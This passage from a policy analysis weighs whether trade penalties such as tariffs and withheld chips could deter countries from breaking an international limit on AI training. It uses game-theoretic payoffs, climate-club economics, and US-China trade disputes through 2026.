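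In practice, findings of a breach are often neither certain nor public. Silverstein describes how a country with good sensors might keep its evidence secret to protect its sources, or release it too late for others to act. Countries without their own experts could not check the evidence. Private companies now track satellites too, and if one published evidence of a minor or accidental violation, governments might feel obliged to punish a breach they would rather have overlooked.

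Analysts disagree even about events in orbit, where the sensors are better. Operators of tracking networks calibrate their instruments differently and often don't share their assumptions. Silverstein warns that when their results conflict, it can be hard to tell an accident from a false alarm or a hostile act. A government accused of breaching a limit on AI training could say that a suspicious building was a cryptocurrency mine, or that a burst of network traffic came from a permitted job.

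An automatic penalty doesn't remove these arguments. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, certified countries would close their markets to an offender by default once it lost its certificate, so the offender would dispute the finding instead of the penalty. A secret training run could finish during the dispute. An innocent government could clear its name quickly by letting inspectors in, but it might refuse in order to protect military secrets at the site.

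When the evidence of a breach is doubtful, trade measures have one advantage over the threat to resume training. If inspectors later clear the accused country, its suppliers can deliver the chips they held back. A rival that resumed training because of a false alarm could not undo what it had learned, and might already have trained a model as dangerous as the one it feared.

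## Whether the threat to cut off trade is large enough and believable

Governments can easily reverse a trade penalty, but the threat of one deters a breach only if it meets two conditions. The expected loss from the penalty must be greater than the gain from the breach. And after a breach, the countries that made the threat must prefer cutting off trade to leaving the breach unpunished.

### How large a breach the penalty would deter

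The first test, whether the threat is large enough, depends on the offender's expected loss. This is the chance that others detect the breach, multiplied by the yearly loss and by the number of years the penalty lasts. If, for illustration, the chance of detection is 50 per cent and the penalty costs the offender 3 per cent of its GDP a year for five years, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × 5, or 7.5 per cent of one year's GDP. The penalty deters only breaches worth less than that to the offender.

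Frontier AI could easily be worth more. If a breach added half a percentage point to growth in each of the five years, the country's income would be 0.5 per cent higher in the first year and 1 per cent higher in the second, rising to 2.5 per cent in the fifth. These gains add up to 7.5 per cent of a year's GDP, enough to cover the expected loss, and the economy would still be larger after the penalty ended.

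If the breach gave a country a decisive lead in AI within a year, the penalty would deter even less. That country could force the others to resume trade, so only the first year's loss would count. The expected loss would fall to 1.5 per cent of GDP, or 3 per cent if detection were certain.

Making the threat believable is harder than making it large enough, because the training run is over by the time anyone punishes it. Suppose the penalty costs the countries that impose it 1 per cent of GDP a year for five years, and another breach would cost them half a year's GDP. Imposing the penalty is then worthwhile only if it makes another breach at least ten percentage points less likely. The offender can also promise access to its new, better AI to any country that won't impose the penalty.

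### Adding a trade penalty to Gan's game

In Gan's game, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for breaking out undetected and 1.0 if its rival detects the breakout in time and restarts development. If a trade penalty takes another 0.5 from a country that is caught, the expected payoff from breaking out is 3.2 − 2.7q, where q is the chance of timely detection. The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout then falls from 32 to 26 per cent.

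With the penalty, the countries could also use a shorter response window. In Gan's example, the most monitoring either country would pay for produces one finding every 18 months on average. The shortest workable window is therefore 18 × ln(2.2/1.5), or 6.9 months, without the penalty and 18 × ln(2.7/2.0), or 5.4 months, with it. Because the window shrinks during the pause, the penalty would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to about month 25 or 26.

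This calculation leaves out the loss to the sender, the country that imposes the penalty. If cutting off trade reduced the sender's payoff by 0.2, it would get 1.0 by restarting development without the penalty and 0.8 by doing both. It would therefore restart without cutting off trade, and the trade threat would fail the second test.

A penalty of 0.5 is also very large on Gan's scale, where survival is worth 1, not counting any strategic control over AI. If survival is worth 30 years' income, the figure used earlier for a ban on the best AI model, then 0.5 is 15 years' income. Losing 3 per cent of GDP for five years would be a penalty of only 0.005 and would lower the detection needed from 31.8 to 31.7 per cent. The conversion is rough, but an ordinary trade penalty would hardly affect the decision of a government that saw the stakes this way, unless it was already close to indifferent about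 breaking out.

A large penalty would help most where the threat to restart isn't credible. In the earlier variant with strategic control worth 2.5, the rival would rather wait than restart, so without a penalty nothing deters a breakout. A penalty of 0.5 would deter one if the chance of detection was at least 35 per cent, but a penalty of 0.005 would not, even if detection was certain.

### How a trade club could hold together

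Economists have studied trade penalties mainly as a way to enforce environmental treaties. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. Such a clause keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the threat works, every country joins and trade goes on as before.

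The minimum-membership clause matters because members also lose trade when they shut out other countries. Suppose ten identical countries each earn 1 from trading with each of the others. Membership costs 4, and members trade only with one another. If six countries have joined, a seventh would gain six trading partners and lose three. The net gain of 3 is less than the cost of membership, so it stays out. If seven have joined, an eighth would gain seven partners and lose two, and the net gain of 5 is enough to make it join. With a minimum of eight members, no country has to give up trade until membership is worth the cost. The 20 per cent thresholds in the middle-power plan serve the same purpose.

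In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how large the penalty would have to be. The members of a climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

Without a tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices up to $25, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved nearly all of them. But at $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

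In one of Nordhaus's examples, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have already joined the club. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it is $44.1 billion better off inside. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion the United States gains by taxing the remaining outsiders. Avoiding the tariff is worth the other $15.6 billion, which would be enough on its own to outweigh the $8.2 billion advantage of staying out.

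This tariff passes the second test because it benefits the countries that impose it. They collect revenue, and if they buy a lot, foreign suppliers cut their prices to keep selling. The satellite charge worked similarly when the government kept the money.

Nordhaus's model may overstate how much a country gains by imposing a tariff. In the model, a 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 per cent, or about $13 billion in 2011. The United States imported about $400 billion of goods from China that year, so the tariff would have raised only about $4 billion in revenue. However, Nordhaus found that changing the assumptions about these benefits had almost no effect on the results.

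Unlike a tariff, an import ban raises no revenue for the country imposing it and does not get that country cheaper imports. Nordhaus's results therefore support a tariff on an offender's ordinary exports more than a ban on importing its AI. Withholding chips raises no revenue either, but it costs the seller little while chips are scarce.

The $100 carbon price is probably the closest comparison to a training limit, because it requires countries to give up a lot. Most countries preferred to pay the tariff. That left fewer members to impose it, so staying out cost even less. With medium tariffs, the average carbon price worldwide was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50. Stricter training limits could likewise achieve less than looser ones if they drove members away.

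Nordhaus's model also leaves out catastrophe thresholds. He suggests that near such a threshold, an agreement might survive one country's departure but not several countries joining and leaving.

### What happens if outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that a new treaty would change trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2024) lets outsiders retaliate. In its model, a few countries start the club, set a carbon price and choose the trade penalties that serve them best, and the other countries then decide whether to join.

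| Founding members | Highest carbon price at which every country joins | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $37 | 13.7% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.3% |
| EU, United States and China | $90 | 28.2% |

Emissions would fall by 6.5 per cent if every country chose its own policy without a club, and by 41 per cent under full global cooperation. A club can still be useful if other countries retaliate, but how useful depends heavily on which countries found it. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour warn that a club without China might split the world economy into eastern and western blocs.

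A club would be harder to build around a training limit, because if the United States or China broke the limit, the club would lose one of its largest markets just when it needed to impose the penalty.

Other models give less encouraging results. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that the threat of an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, although in some cases it stabilised an agreement that would otherwise have collapsed. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* shows that sanctions can also hinder cooperation by making it cheaper for a country to act alone. That country then needs a treaty less, and its threat to do nothing unless others join becomes less believable.

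Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, propose a tariff surcharge of up to 10 per cent on most imports from non-members. They acknowledge that the club's success may depend on the United States joining, or at least not retaliating. A coalition that tried to limit American AI training could not count on the United States to do either.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

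*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes two trade threats that worked without being carried out. In one case, the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and WTO panels ruled against them. The EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to start.

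The EU was trying to reverse an ordinary trade measure, and the United States could give way without endangering its security. The WTO had already ruled on who was at fault. A coalition that accused a country of secret AI training would be asking for much more, probably on weaker evidence.

The other case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading these chemicals, and products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. Without the ban, production could have moved to those countries, which could then have exported to members. The ban protected members' efforts even if it persuaded no one to join, which made the threat believable. Barrett reports that the threat was enough to change countries' behaviour and that members never had to impose the ban.

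Withholding chips from a country outside the agreement makes it harder for frontier training to move there, which gives members some of the same protection even if that country never joins.

The Montreal negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them in a factory. Experts concluded that such a ban was not feasible, and the parties never adopted it. A ban on everything made with the help of a forbidden AI model would face the same problem.

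The Montreal Protocol had other supports besides trade threats. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs. Replacements for the ozone-depleting chemicals were affordable, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. A frontier AI developer has no comparable substitute to sell if a limit stops its largest training runs.

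Barrett doubts that broad trade penalties would work as well for climate change. More severe penalties are usually less believable, and countries that consider a penalty unfair may start a trade war. Negotiators who expect real penalties may also weaken the rules so that nobody has to apply the penalties. In an AI agreement, they might set the training cap so high that no country would be likely to exceed it.

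### Trade threats against regulation

Governments have also used trade threats to stop other countries from regulating. In 2012 the EU began to require airlines to hold carbon permits for flights to and from its airports, even for the parts of a flight outside Europe. This was effectively a market-access condition, and the EU's highest court had upheld it. But China told its airlines not to comply and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and the United States passed a law allowing its government to bar American airlines from taking part. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe. Four years later, governments agreed on a weaker global scheme in which airlines offset only the growth in their emissions.

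Shipping followed a similar pattern in 2025. In April, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft framework that would charge ships for emissions above set limits. Before the October vote on adopting it, the United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and extra port fees. Delegates then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The threats were probably not the only reason, since several oil producers also opposed the framework and Saudi Arabia proposed the postponement.

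The link between pressure and outcome was clearer in Canada. In June 2025, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August, Trump tried to discourage other countries from taxing or regulating digital companies by threatening tariffs and limits on American chip exports.

These cases show that trade threats can change government policy, but they favour the side that wants to prevent a rule. The United States needed only enough votes to delay the shipping framework, while a coalition that wants to enforce a training limit has to keep most of its members together for years.

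The regulations in these cases were also worth much less to governments than a lead in AI might be. Canada could give up a tax without worrying that a rival would gain a military advantage.

### What the United States and China could cost each other

The 2025 trade conflict shows how the United States and China respond when one seriously harms the other's economy. In April, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In May, a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week.

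The two governments agreed in May to cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points, so the highest rates lasted only about five weeks. A penalty for breaking a training limit might not last much longer. If it cost the offender 3 per cent of GDP a year but ended after five weeks, and the chance of detection were 50 per cent, the expected loss would be less than 0.15 per cent of a year's GDP.

The conflict escalated again in October 2025, when China announced much wider controls on rare earths and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. At the end of the month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Chinese pressure had changed American policy on technology exports, which the United States would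 rely on to enforce a training limit.

China sells far more to the United States than it buys from it. In 2024, according to American figures, China sold about $439 billion of goods to the United States, or about 2.3 per cent of Chinese GDP. American goods exports to China were about $144 billion, or 0.5 per cent of American GDP. Both figures overstate the income each country would lose by losing these sales, because exporters can find other customers. China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, yet its overall trade surplus reached a record of about $1.2 trillion.

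The cost of losing imports is harder to estimate. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. But the closure of the Ford plant shows that lacking a cheap part can halt production of a much more valuable product. The cost would also depend on how quickly companies found other suppliers.

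The United States would therefore struggle to inflict a loss of 3 per cent a year on China just by refusing its goods. A wider coalition could do more damage, but would also lose more itself. The head of the WTO warned in April 2025 that splitting the world economy into two blocs could reduce global output by nearly 7 per cent in the long run. A penalty on that scale is more likely to be large enough, but it would be less believable because the countries imposing it would bear much of the loss.

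### AI and trade on the same agenda

By late 2026 the two governments were discussing AI and trade at the same summits. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, while trade and military talks continued, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Before the meeting, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) had listed the truce deadline and new export controls among the main issues. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed tariff reductions of about $60 billion and agreed to maintain the truce.

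Accounts differ on how much Trump and Xi settled. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that their meeting with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after Trump and Xi met. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal would test the truce.

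China still had ways to respond. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) gave 10 January as the deadline for extending the truce. China had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest American chip rules. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to stop the spiral of additional export controls and should negotiate with friendly members of Trump's team.

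Because the same leaders negotiate over chips, minerals, tariffs and AI safety, they could in principle offer chips or lower tariffs in return for a training limit. But they would first have to stop using chips and tariffs to bargain for other things. If China gets access to chips by resuming mineral exports, the United States can't offer the same access again in return for limiting training. And if the United States threatens to cut off the chips over a later breach of the training limit, China can threaten to stop exporting minerals again.

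### Whether anyone has tied trade to a training limit

No government is known to have made trade conditional on keeping a training limit, and the best-known recent plan from an AI company's leader relies on domestic law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of these measures would make a country's trade depend on how much compute it uses for training.

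Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports for another reason, which would still apply if China accepted a training limit. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the restrictions with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in compute and argues that the United States should not make it easier for China to catch up.

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed, three include export controls on AI chips and two would cap chip production. These measures mainly keep chips within a monitored system, and the survey does not examine how the agreements would penalise violations. Trager and colleagues' certificates and the middle-power plan's rising penalties come closer to a threat to cut off trade.

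A draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book arguing against building superintelligence, provides for trade penalties. Except in an emergency, countries would try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans before resorting to sabotage or military strikes. The draft's article on these measures does not set the size of a trade penalty or require any country to impose one. It forbids parties to retaliate against justified sabotage or strikes, but that rule would not bind a country outside the treaty.

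If military action is possible, a trade penalty too small to deter a breach by itself could still serve as a warning that worse will follow. But other countries would then have to believe the military threat, and carrying it out against a nuclear power could do far more harm than any trade embargo.

Advanced AI could also change how much trade is worth. Finke expects great powers to comply to protect their reputations. Those reputations are especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which Finke considers uncertain. If a country broke the limit and gained AI that could replace much of what it imports, losing access to foreign suppliers would hurt it less.
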